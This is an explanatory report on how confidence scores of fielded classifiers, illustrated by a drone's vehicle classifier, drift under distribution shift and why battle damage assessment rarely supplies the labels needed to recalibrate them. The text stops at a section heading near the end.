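# Recalibrating fielded models when outcomes are confirmed late, rarely or never

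## What does a confidence score promise, and how can the promise fail after fielding?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or radar returns, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the chance that the answer is right. An operator can use the score to decide whether to act on the answer or look again, but only if the score matches how often the model is right. Developers can check this before fielding because they know the correct answers for their test cases. In the field, the cases change, and most of the correct answers arrive late or never. Recalibration changes how a model's raw output is converted into the displayed score, without retraining the model. This is difficult in the field because there are so few correct answers to check the scores against.

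Suppose a drone carries a camera and a classifier that labels each vehicle "armed" or "other". The developers tested the classifier on images of vehicles whose status they knew, and 90% of the "armed" labels with a score of about 0.9 were correct. An operator abroad now sees an "armed" label with a score of 0.9, but nobody has yet shown that 90% of such labels are correct there too.

### Calibration and accuracy

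Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers scored 0.9 about 90% are right, of those scored 0.6 about 60%, and so on along the scale. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

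where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the score. Accuracy and calibration come apart easily. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores give an operator no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that is right 95% of the time and attaches 0.99 to everything is far more accurate and less well calibrated.

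The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of answers in a bin that are right, and conf is the mean score of all answers in that bin. As an invented example, suppose the drone made 200 "armed" calls in testing and then 200 in the field, with the same scores both times.

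| Score range | Calls | Mean score | Right in testing | Gap | Right in the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 40 | 0.60 | 26 (65%) | 0.05 | 26 (65%) | 0.05 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 60 | 0.75 | 42 (70%) | 0.05 | 42 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 (90%) | 0.00 | 70 (70%) | 0.20 |

In testing, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025. In the field, it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, five times as large. All of the increase comes from the top bin, which holds the calls an operator is most likely to trust. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In testing, the lowest bin was right more often than its mean score and the middle bin less often, so the overall averages (mean score 0.795, share right 0.79) are almost equal even though both bins are miscalibrated.

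ECE depends on where the bins are drawn, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that it is sensitive to small test sets, which are the only kind a fielded unit is likely to have. It also gives a perfect score to the model that attaches 0.7 to everything. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). At a stated probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell the classes apart, so a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated, as scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration* warns.

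### How recalibration works

Raw scores from modern neural networks are often too high. Guo and colleagues found an ECE between 4 and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried, and 16.5% for one deep network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. They attribute this partly to training, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training penalty by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network with a task similar to the drone's, judging whether an image contains a vehicle. Its scores are too close to 0 and 1 until recalibration makes them less extreme.

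Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The last layer of a network produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a vehicle gets a logit of 4.3 for "armed" and 1.0 for "other", softmax gives "armed" a probability of 0.96. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, the temperature $T$, before softmax is applied. With $T$ = 1.5, the same vehicle gets a probability of 0.90 for "armed". A temperature above 1 lowers the highest probability, and one below 1 raises it.

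Engineers find $T$ using reference data, which are labelled cases collected before fielding. A label is the confirmed correct answer for one case. They run the finished network on cases it did not train on and keep the logits. Then they search for the $T$ that minimises the average of −log $q$, where $q$ is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the correct class. Confident wrong answers raise this average sharply, so an overconfident network ends up with a $T$ above 1. The engineers then fix $T$ and divide the logits by it in every later case. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so this changes the confidence score but never turns an "armed" call into "other".

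The method cut the CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, using 5,000 images set aside for fitting. Guo and colleagues state that this requires the training, fitting and test data to come from the same distribution.

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. It passes the logit $z$ through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The extra term $b$ shifts every score up or down. This matters with two classes, because a temperature can pull the winning score towards 0.5 but never below it. If decoys ever made the drone's "armed" calls right only three times in ten, no temperature could lower their scores to 0.3. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows the effect in models that stated near-certainty while doing little better than chance. For one of them, a temperature reduced the ECE from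 0.687 only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a fixed curve, requiring only that a higher raw score never gets a lower displayed one. It can undo any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it merges scores that used to differ. In the same study of language models, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. An operator who acts only above some threshold then has fewer thresholds to choose from.

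More flexible recalibration methods need more labels. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends Platt scaling for small samples and isotonic regression above roughly 1,000 cases, citing Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found the same ordering with smaller samples. To cut one model's calibration error below 65% of its original value, each group of similar questions needed 10 labelled items for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 80 for isotonic regression. Temperature scaling hardly improved beyond 10 items. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 and ended with an error of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. In some settings, temperature scaling does benefit from more data. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual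 Transformers* (2026) reports that its expected calibration error on an image task was 0.024 with 250 fitting cases and 0.011 with 5,000.

These requirements are easy to meet for a developer with an archive of test images, but harder for a unit that would have to send someone to look at each vehicle. Labels gathered before fielding cannot replace labels from the field if conditions there differ from those in the test.

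### Three ways the field can differ from the test

Distribution shift is any difference between the reference data and the field data in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. This distribution factors in two ways, $P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, but not the chance of each label given an input. The drone moves from open desert to a wooded valley, where trees half hide more of the vehicles. Any particular picture is as likely as before to show an armed vehicle. Calibration can still fail, because the 0.9 was an average over the test mix. For example, "armed" calls scored 0.9 might be right 95% of the time for vehicles in the open and 75% of the time for half-hidden ones. If three quarters of these calls in testing concerned vehicles in the open, 90% were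 right overall. If three quarters of them in the valley concern half-hidden vehicles, only 80% are right.

Label shift changes the share of each class, $P(y)$, but not how members of each class look. After a ceasefire, for example, most of the traffic is civilian. If half of the vehicles in the test were armed, a calibrated score of 0.9 is nine times as likely for an armed vehicle as for an unarmed one. If only one vehicle in ten is armed in the field, unarmed vehicles outnumber armed ones nine to one. This cancels the evidence from the image, so an "armed" call that still displays 0.9 is right half the time. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports the same effect in a fault classifier for a space launcher. The classifier's scores were fairly accurate on one test set but badly off on a second, where the share of failures differed from that in the calibration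 data.

Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the same input. For example, an enemy might replace a third of its armed vehicles with inflatable decoys, which count as "other". If the decoys are good, the images and scores do not change, but "armed" calls scored at 0.9 are now right only about 60% of the time, and this drop cannot be detected from unlabelled images.

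Real deployments mix the three kinds of shift. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, lists several things that can leave a battlefield vision system miscalibrated, including terrain, weather, new cameras, camouflage and adversaries who deliberately alter how their tanks look. In radar, a change in background clutter may alter both what a class looks like and the chance of a label given the signal, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). The distinctions still matter because each correction method assumes that one factor changes and another stays fixed. It is also hard to tell from a failed correction which kind of shift occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of recalibration across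 subject areas, does not infer concept shift just because one correction for covariate shift failed.

### What shift does to a calibrated score

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much of a model's calibration survives when cloud obscures its images. They put a small classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image networks and tested them on four sets of satellite and aerial scenes. For each combination, they fitted a temperature on 400 clean images and never refitted it, as if a developer had calibrated the model and then shipped it. They then added synthetic cloud at five levels, covering from about a fifth of the pixels to all of them.

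On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and the ECE was below 0.04, even without the temperature. At the third grade of cloud, accuracy fell to 0.34 but the scores did not fall with it, and almost every network became overconfident. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, the ECE rose to 0.400 without the temperature and 0.403 with it. For those pretrained on everyday photographs, the figures were 0.241 and 0.251. The fitted temperature, which helped on clean images, therefore did not help under cloud. Discarding the least confident tenth of the answers did not help under heavy cloud either, because so many of the errors had high scores.

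The ranking of the 16 networks by calibration on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under the third grade of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A buyer who runs an acceptance test on clean images therefore learns little about which model will be best calibrated in bad weather.

The clouds were artificial and the scenes were land cover rather than vehicles, so the exact figures should not carry over to a drone. Severity also matters. Motion blur did much less damage than cloud, with 13 of the 16 networks keeping an ECE below 0.2 at the third grade. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that corrections fitted in advance help under mild corruption but can leave scores worse than no correction under severe corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues studied naturally occurring shifts, such as new hospital scanners and camera locations, in 420 trained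 models. Some ways of fitting the correction held up better than others, but improving calibration under shift often worsened it under the original conditions. A unit that does not know whether conditions have changed therefore cannot tell whether such a correction will improve or worsen its model's calibration.

Recalibrating on fresh labels can reduce calibration error. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) scored loans issued from 2010 to 2018 with a model trained on earlier ones. Without updates, the model had a mean ECE of 0.035. Refitting isotonic regression every year on the previous year's outcomes lowered this to 0.026, although the model's reliability also varied more from year to year. The gain is small, and while lenders do eventually learn who repaid, the experiment assumes they know about every default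 from one year in time for the next.

### Four label regimes

Whether a fielded model can be put right depends on what comes back. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, offer a convenient notation. The model meets case $i$ at time $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$. The label arrives at a time $o_i$, which may be the same moment, any later one, or infinity if nobody ever finds out. At time $t$ the usable evidence is the set

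$$S_t = \{(x_i, y_i) : i \le t \text{ and } o_i \le t\}.$$

Labels are delayed when $o_i$ is finite but later than $i$. For example, a ground patrol might reach the drone's target three weeks after the call. The engineers can then recalibrate, but with data on vehicles from three weeks ago. If the enemy has brought in decoys since, the new mapping fits conditions that no longer exist.

Labels are selective when the chance that $o_i$ is finite depends on the correct answer or on the model's advice. Of the hundred field calls scored 0.9, 70 were right. Suppose burning ammunition identifies 63 of the 70 armed vehicles, while only 7 of the 30 others ever get a visit. Then 63 of the 70 confirmed calls are right, or 90%, and the score looks perfectly calibrated. The model's advice also affects which vehicles get labels, because if nobody follows up vehicles that it calls "other", the armed ones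 among them get none.

Labels can be wrong, so $\tilde{y}_i$ denotes the reported label, which may differ from $y_i$. An analyst working from blurred video might record 20 of the 30 wrongly called vehicles as armed. If reports came in on all hundred calls, they would again show 90%.

Labels are absent when $o_i$ is infinite, as it is for many military targets because nobody can reach the site or has time to visit it. One kind of case can have several of these problems at once. For example, the patrol that arrives three weeks late may visit only the strikes that someone reported as successes. If every $o_i$ is infinite, $S_t$ stays empty, so nobody can fill in the field columns of the table, and the drone keeps displaying the 0.9 that its developers fitted to the reference data.

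## Why are the outcomes of military engagements so hard to confirm?

Armed forces use battle damage assessment (BDA) to try to find out what their attacks achieved. Commanders order it mainly to decide whether to strike a target again, and a report can be enough for that decision without showing whether the classifier identified the target correctly. BDA reports, the obvious place to look for the labels that the drone's engineers lack, may therefore not contain them.

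### How battle damage assessment works

*Less Is More* (Sgro, 2017), a student paper from the US Air Force's staff college, describes the three judgements that US joint doctrine calls for. Physical damage is what the weapon did to the target, such as a hole in a bunker roof. Functional damage is how much of its job the target can no longer do. The target-system judgement covers the effect on the larger system the target belongs to, such as whether an air defence network can still guide its missiles after losing one radar.

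A weapon can hit its target and do little damage, and the extent of the damage does not always show whether the target still works. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives examples of both in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), its evaluation of the 1991 air war against Iraq. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Baghdad's air defence operations centre but left only small craters in its concrete roof, which was eleven feet thick. In another case, analysts judged an air defence radar only 50% degraded but out of operation, and advised against another strike. Commanders care most about function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a US manual on targeting, defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary.

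Each regional US command has an intelligence centre that is responsible for getting the assessments produced and can ask other commands and agencies for help. The analysts draw on cockpit and weapon video, reports from troops and spotters, satellite and aircraft imagery, intercepted signals, informants and open sources. But according to Sgro, the first reports usually rest on a single source, more often than not a visual sighting of the target.

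Analysts assess damage in phases. In 1991, they reported orally in phase I whether a mission had hit or missed. In phase II, they used imagery to describe the damage and its effect on the target's function. In phase III, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) combined all available sources, which took longer. Current doctrine also has three phases, but the first covers physical damage, the second adds functional damage and the third covers the target system.

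How long confirmation takes depends partly on how reports are sent. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes the findings of a Pentagon programme that observed US exercises in South Korea and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In a 2002 exercise, two versions of a military message format did not match, and mission reports piled up for 24 hours. Damage assessments appeared on the command's website up to four hours late. The analysts relied almost entirely on imagery, although the simulation could generate reports from more than 50 other collection assets. Many of the people sent to help them had no training in battle damage assessment, a problem that recurred in both wars.

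### A hit does not confirm an identification

A model's score might answer any of three questions about a vehicle, and a damage report does not help equally with all of them.

| Question | What would settle it | What a damage report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an armed vehicle? | Inspecting the vehicle or its wreck, or independent intelligence about it | Often nothing, unless the damage gives a clue, such as exploding ammunition |
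| Did the weapon hit it? | Video or imagery of the impact | Usually an answer, if someone was watching |
| Does it still work? | Seeing whether it moves, transmits or fires again | An estimate that may change as more sources come in |

Suppose the drone's classifier labels 100 vehicles "armed" with a score of about 0.9, and 70 of them are armed. Its operators strike all 100 and hit 80, of which 56 are armed and 24 are not. An engineer who records every confirmed hit as a correct classification would put the classifier's accuracy at 80%. The figure would still be 80% if none of the vehicles had been armed, because it measures the accuracy of the weapons, not the classifier. Fitting a new temperature to these records would pull the score towards the 80% hit rate instead of the 70% of vehicles that were armed.

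The 2019 US strike on a van at Barisha, in north-western Syria, clearly hit its target, but whether the men it hit were combatants is disputed. During the October raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, a US helicopter fired on the van, killing two men and wounding a third. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in surveillance imagery, had reportedly flagged the vehicle. The US military says the van was heading towards its troops and did not turn back after warning shots. It treated the men as combatants and rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. Critics of the strike consider the van's movement weak evidence of who was inside. The survivor and the dead men's relatives told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were civilians who happened to be driving past.

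The correct label depends on what the model's output meant. If it meant only "vehicle", it was right whoever was in the van, but there is still no agreement seven years later on whether "hostile vehicle" would have been right, and more imagery of the wreck would not settle that question.

### The 1991 Gulf War

The 43-day air campaign against Iraq is the best-documented case of how much BDA leaves out. Central Command had identified 772 strategic targets by the end of the war, and a later database of strikes lists 862. DIA wrote phase III reports on 432 of them. It assessed the targets that interested planners most, some more than ten times, and GAO warns that these may not be representative of the rest.

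GAO could match 357 of the assessed targets with data on the strikes against them. It rated the attacks on 190 of these as fully successful and those on the other 167 as not fully successful, which is a success rate of 53% among targets with usable records. The rate for all 862 targets in the database could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the attacks on the remaining 505 fully succeeded, to 81%, if all of them did.

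GAO gave the second rating both to targets that still worked and to those where DIA had too little data to confirm success. This made sense for planners, who kept a target on the list and sent more aircraft if its assessment was missing or inconclusive. But using the ratings as labels would count those unknown outcomes as failures. Some final reports may also date from before the last strikes on a target, so the ratings would miss any later damage.

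Even the completed assessments were uncertain, and after the war nobody tried to update or verify the vast majority of them. Some images were taken before the attack they were meant to assess, because bad weather or a change of plan had delayed the strike. Others showed the wrong side of the building. DIA told GAO that its analysts became more reliable as they gained experience, so reports from the first week may be less reliable than those from the last.

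Analysts also struggled to tell which weapon had caused the damage. Aircraft of different types often bombed the same point before anyone photographed it. The Joint Chiefs estimated in April 1991 that 85% of the Tomahawk missiles had hit their targets, but they assumed that a Tomahawk had caused all the damage wherever one had been aimed. A later study by DIA and the Center for Naval Analyses concluded that about as many of the missiles had failed to arrive as had hit. The study counted a missile as a hit even if it landed in the dirt some distance away and a fragment caused minor damage to the target. It left out 30 missiles that had burst in the air because the imagery could not show what they had done.

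Bomb hits can be hard to confirm even when the aircraft carries cameras to film them. The Air Force reported an 80% hit rate for the F-117 stealth aircraft, which had such cameras, but GAO found that many of the claimed hits had no supporting video or conflicted with other records. It put the rate between 55 and 80%. A hit was also poor evidence that the target had been destroyed. Damage assessments covered 11 of the air defence targets that F-117s attacked on the first night, and they confirmed only two complete kills.

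The records were worse for vehicles, which are closest to the drone's task. Aircraft flew about 37,500 strikes against Iraqi ground forces in the 38 days before the ground campaign, but the databases mostly list these by area of desert rather than by individual tank or truck. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an unclassified summary of the evaluation, pilots said they could not tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, or whether it was already destroyed.

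Two studies tried to count the tanks afterwards. The CIA used aerial photographs of 12 Iraqi divisions and credited air attack with every tank that had not moved to where the ground fighting took place. This gave 1,135 of 2,665 tanks, or 43%, but included any that had broken down or been abandoned. An Army intelligence team examined 163 tanks on the ground and found 78 that the Iraqis had left intact or blown up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which the team attributed only 28 to aircraft. The team examined whatever tanks it could find, so its figures may not hold for the rest. The two results are hard to compare, but both were lower than the air forces' first claims.

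Assessments can also miss targets that were never on the list. The wartime reports rated 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed. United Nations inspectors later inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons and found some at Khamisiyah, which was not on the planners' list of these sites. BDA can also miss armed vehicles that the drone classifies as "other", because it is done only after an attack.

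*GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an editorial from the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, objected that GAO had based its evaluation's main conclusions on the damage assessments it had complained were faulty. It quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who said that GAO had averaged all the strikes between one assessment and the next, so a raid on the first night against intact defences counted for as much as a later one against a weakened enemy. The editorial also defended dropping two guided bombs on a target. The first was often enough, and planners sent the second as insurance.

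These objections weaken GAO's comparisons between expensive and cheap aircraft, and GAO conceded that the data did not allow direct comparisons. But they do not fill the gaps in the record. If anything, they give another reason not to use it as a set of labels, since one assessment after five raids cannot provide five separate outcomes. The Pentagon accepted that BDA had fallen short, but told GAO that the problems would never be fully solved because assessment will never be perfect as long as there are hostilities.

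### Kosovo, 1999

After bombing Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999, NATO had free access to the ground where the targets had stood, which it had lacked in most of Iraq, but this did not settle how many targets it had hit. NATO sent a team to Kosovo to check the pilots' reports against wrecks, cockpit video, imagery and other intelligence, and announced the results that September. In May 2000, *Newsweek* published much lower figures from an earlier Air Force report, based on what investigators had found on the ground.

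| | Pilots' reports | NATO's confirmed strikes | Found on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 181 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 317 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery (with mortars in the first two counts) | 857 | 389 | 20 |

*Newsweek* accused the Pentagon of burying the lower count. NATO and the Air Force replied that wrecks were only part of the evidence and that the Yugoslav army had had time to remove damaged vehicles. Either count could be wrong, because a count of wrecks misses tanks that were hit and then towed away, and video of an explosion may show a strike on one of the decoys the Yugoslav army had set out.

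If a model had given each of the pilots' 181 tank reports a score of 0.9, its developers could have concluded that it was right 51% of the time or 8% of the time, depending on which count they used as labels. Both figures are below 90%, so the developers would have known to lower the score, but not by how much.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Even with better sensors, damage is still hard to confirm, especially when the target is underground. In June 2025, US aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. President Trump immediately said the sites had been obliterated. Within days, news organisations reported a preliminary DIA assessment that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. The CIA director then said that rebuilding the key facilities would take years, and in early July the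 Pentagon put the delay at up to two years.

The disagreement was mostly about how much damage the bombs had done, not whether they had hit, because satellites could photograph the holes above Fordow but not the centrifuges below. The estimates also covered different things, so an analyst could be right about the damage and wrong about the delay. "Obliterated" describes physical damage, while a delay in months or years is a judgement about the whole nuclear programme, including any enriched uranium or spare equipment that Iran had moved elsewhere.

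Estimates from the 2026 war differ even more plainly. In June, President Trump said that Iran had 22% of its missiles left. US assessments reported in November put the remainder at half the arsenal or more. Iran may have rearmed in the five months between the two figures, which could explain part of the gap. Rearmament would also make the June figure harder to check, because a missile counted in November could have survived the strikes or been built after them.

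### Surveillance for the next target or the last one

Many outcomes stay unknown because nobody checks them. The aircraft, satellites and analysts that could examine a target after a strike are also used to search for new targets. Diehl and Sloan call this a continuous tug-of-war, because there never seem to be enough of these assets for both jobs. Some officers think that battle damage assessment (BDA) already takes too many of them.

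When surveillance is scarce, other tasks usually take priority over damage assessment. Sgro reports that commanders gave it a low priority during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so very little intelligence was collected for it. More equipment has not ended the shortage, because demand has grown too. In 2016, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Joseph Dunford, said that the number of surveillance aircraft available to commanders had risen by 600% since 2007, yet the Air Force was meeting less than 30% of their stated requirements. During those years, US drones could fly over Iraq and Afghanistan almost at will. Sgro expects that against an enemy that can shoot them down, a prediction may be the only assessment available.

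Some commanders already accept predictions of damage. If a guided bomb nearly always destroys a certain kind of building, they may assume it has done so and move on. Sgro proposes taking this further by combining a small number of real assessments with test data and past results to estimate the outcomes of strikes that nobody observed. He warns that unpredictable acts by third parties and the confusion of war could make such estimates misleading. According to Diehl and Sloan, opponents of relying on predicted damage object that it does not show whether the target still functions or how its loss affected the wider system.

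A commander with no other information may reasonably rely on a predicted outcome, but an engineer should not use one to check a confidence score, because the prediction contains no new observation of the target. It assumes that the classifier identified the vehicle correctly, then estimates what the bomb did to a vehicle of that kind. If the drone mistakes a truck for an armed vehicle, the predicted outcome is one destroyed armed vehicle.

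Checking scores is a third use for the same surveillance, and neither side competing for it has that use in mind. A commander has little reason to look again at a target that is plainly burning, even if the engineers would like to know what it was.

### Ukraine's ePoints

Small drones have increased the supply of outcome records, because the weapon or a second drone nearby usually films the strike. Ukraine's ePoints scheme uses this footage to award drone units points for confirmed strikes, which they can spend on drones and other equipment through a state-backed online market. The scheme recorded 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, or more than 2,200 a day. This is the largest known stream of outcome records from any war. By comparison, DIA wrote 986 phase III reports in the whole Gulf War.

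The basic rule is that a strike earns no points without video. Units upload their footage, and reviewers check it before awarding points. The number of points depends on the type of target and whether the reviewers judge that the drone destroyed it or only hit it. The reviewers therefore record a judgement on the first two questions in the table above (what the target was and whether the weapon hit it) and on part of the third. Few of the older systems recorded this much about individual vehicles.

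Anyone using such records to calibrate a classifier would still need to handle them carefully. Reviewers see the same kind of picture the operator saw, so a decoy that fools the operator may fool them too. Units have a reason to upload their successes but not their misses, so the sample is biased and would need statistical correction. Crews earn no points for vehicles they examine and leave alone, so even hundreds of thousands of entries cannot show how often "other" was the right answer.

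## What can unlabelled field data reveal about accuracy, and what can they not?

A drone unit may never learn what most of its targets were, but it can keep every image and the model's score for it. These unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed since testing, but no amount of them shows how often the model is right. To estimate accuracy from them, engineers have to make an assumption about how the field data differ from the test data, and two reasonable assumptions can give different estimates for the same images.

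### When the data fix the accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference data, $p_s(x,y)$, and of the distribution of inputs in the field, $p_t(x)$. Engineers never know this much in practice, but the assumption rules out small samples as the cause of the problem. For an arbitrary classifier, field accuracy is identifiable (the available information allows only one value) if and only if $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ together allow only one $p_t(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given each input in the field.

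One direction of the proof is easy. If only one $p_t(y \mid x)$ is possible, engineers can calculate the chance that the model's answer to each field input is right, then average these chances over the inputs to get the model's accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose that $p_t(y \mid x)$ has two possible versions, in worlds A and B, which differ on some images. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that labels an image "other" if "armed" is more likely in A than in B, and "armed" if it is less likely in A. On every image where the worlds differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong in A. The reference data and the field inputs are identical in both worlds, so no calculation from them can give the right error rate for both.

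No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. Two shifts can produce the same unlabelled data but different accuracy. A method returns the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, whether or not its developers state it.

### The same images, two right scores

Suppose the drone's classifier uses only one feature, answering "armed" if a vehicle looks like a tank and "other" if it doesn't. Suppose also that 90% of armed vehicles look like tanks, as do 10% of the others. Half of the vehicles in the test were armed, so out of every 100 vehicles, 45 armed ones and 5 others looked like tanks. The probability that a tank-like vehicle was armed was therefore 45/50, or 0.90. In the field, the share of tank-like vehicles falls from 50% to 26%.

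If this is covariate shift, 90% of the vehicles that look tank-like are still armed, so the right score is still 0.90. If it is label shift, 90% of armed vehicles and 10% of others still look tank-like, but fewer vehicles are armed. For 26% of all vehicles to look tank-like, the armed share must be 20%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Out of every 100 vehicles, 18 armed ones and 8 others now look tank-like, so the right score is 18/26, or 0.69.

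The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, with 26 tank-like images in every 100. Another million images would make the 26% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

The model's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases. Under label shift, its "armed" answers are right less often, but its "other" answers, 74% of the total, are right 97% of the time. A unit could therefore know the model's accuracy exactly and still display the wrong score on every "armed" answer. Even a calibration check on labelled data would miss this error if it pooled the two kinds of answer, because both display 0.90 and together they are right 90% of the time.

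This example is also an exception to a claim by Garg and colleagues about a similar two-class problem. They say that every classifier has different error rates under covariate shift and label shift, but the last step of their proof contains a sign error, and the corrected formula allows the two rates to be equal. Their main result still holds because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy differs between the two worlds.

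Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how a wrong assumption about what has changed in the data can distort an estimate of a model's performance. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They simulated a fall in recorded listening with two different causes. In one case subscribers listened less, and in the other a database fault recorded zeros for people who were still listening. They then used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the field data. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recording of the inputs has changed and keeps the reference labels.

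| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both at once | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held. When both changes happened at once, assuming that performance had not changed would have been better than using either method. A drone unit has a similar problem if its images change and it does not know whether the camera is faulty or the traffic on the road is different.

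### Decoys that leave no trace

Suppose half the vehicles are armed, as in the test, and the enemy then replaces half of the armed ones with decoys. In the drone's images, each decoy looks exactly like the vehicle it replaced. Out of every 200 vehicles, 100 still look tank-like, but only 45 of these are armed instead of 90. The right score for an "armed" call falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

| | Test | Field, covariate shift | Field, label shift | Test conditions plus decoys |
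|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-like images | 50% | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| Vehicles that are armed | 50% | 31% | 20% | 25% |
| Right score for an "armed" call | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Unlabelled data cannot reveal the decoys because the images have not changed. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes the same limit in software that monitors models without labels. Such software checks for changes in the inputs, on the assumption that the link between inputs and labels often changes at the same time, so it detects nothing if only the link changes.

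Some of the drones Russia sends against Ukraine are close to perfect decoys, at least on radar. *Operation False Target* (ABC News), an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, found that Russia was mixing armed drones with unarmed ones that were indistinguishable from them on radar. More than half were unarmed. One Ukrainian sharpshooter, who had shot down a drone stuffed with rags and foam, said his unit found out what kind a drone was only after bringing it down. The practice has continued. *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) gives the air force's count for one overnight attack, which includes both armed drones and decoys.

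Ukraine uses decoys too, including fake ground vehicles. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a video Russia released in which a drone homes in on a dummy M270 rocket launcher.

An engineer who cannot tell which score is right might want to give operators a more cautious answer instead. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to do this, in which the model returns a set of plausible classes that should include the right one at least, say, 90% of the time for every class. Always returning every class would meet this target but would not help an operator. The paper proves that, without labels, a method that guarantees the target may have to return larger sets than necessary. For example, suppose the engineer does not know whether some armed vehicles look like ordinary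 trucks. A method that is safe in either case must often answer "armed or other" for truck-like images, even if no armed vehicle looks like that.

### A detected shift may do no harm

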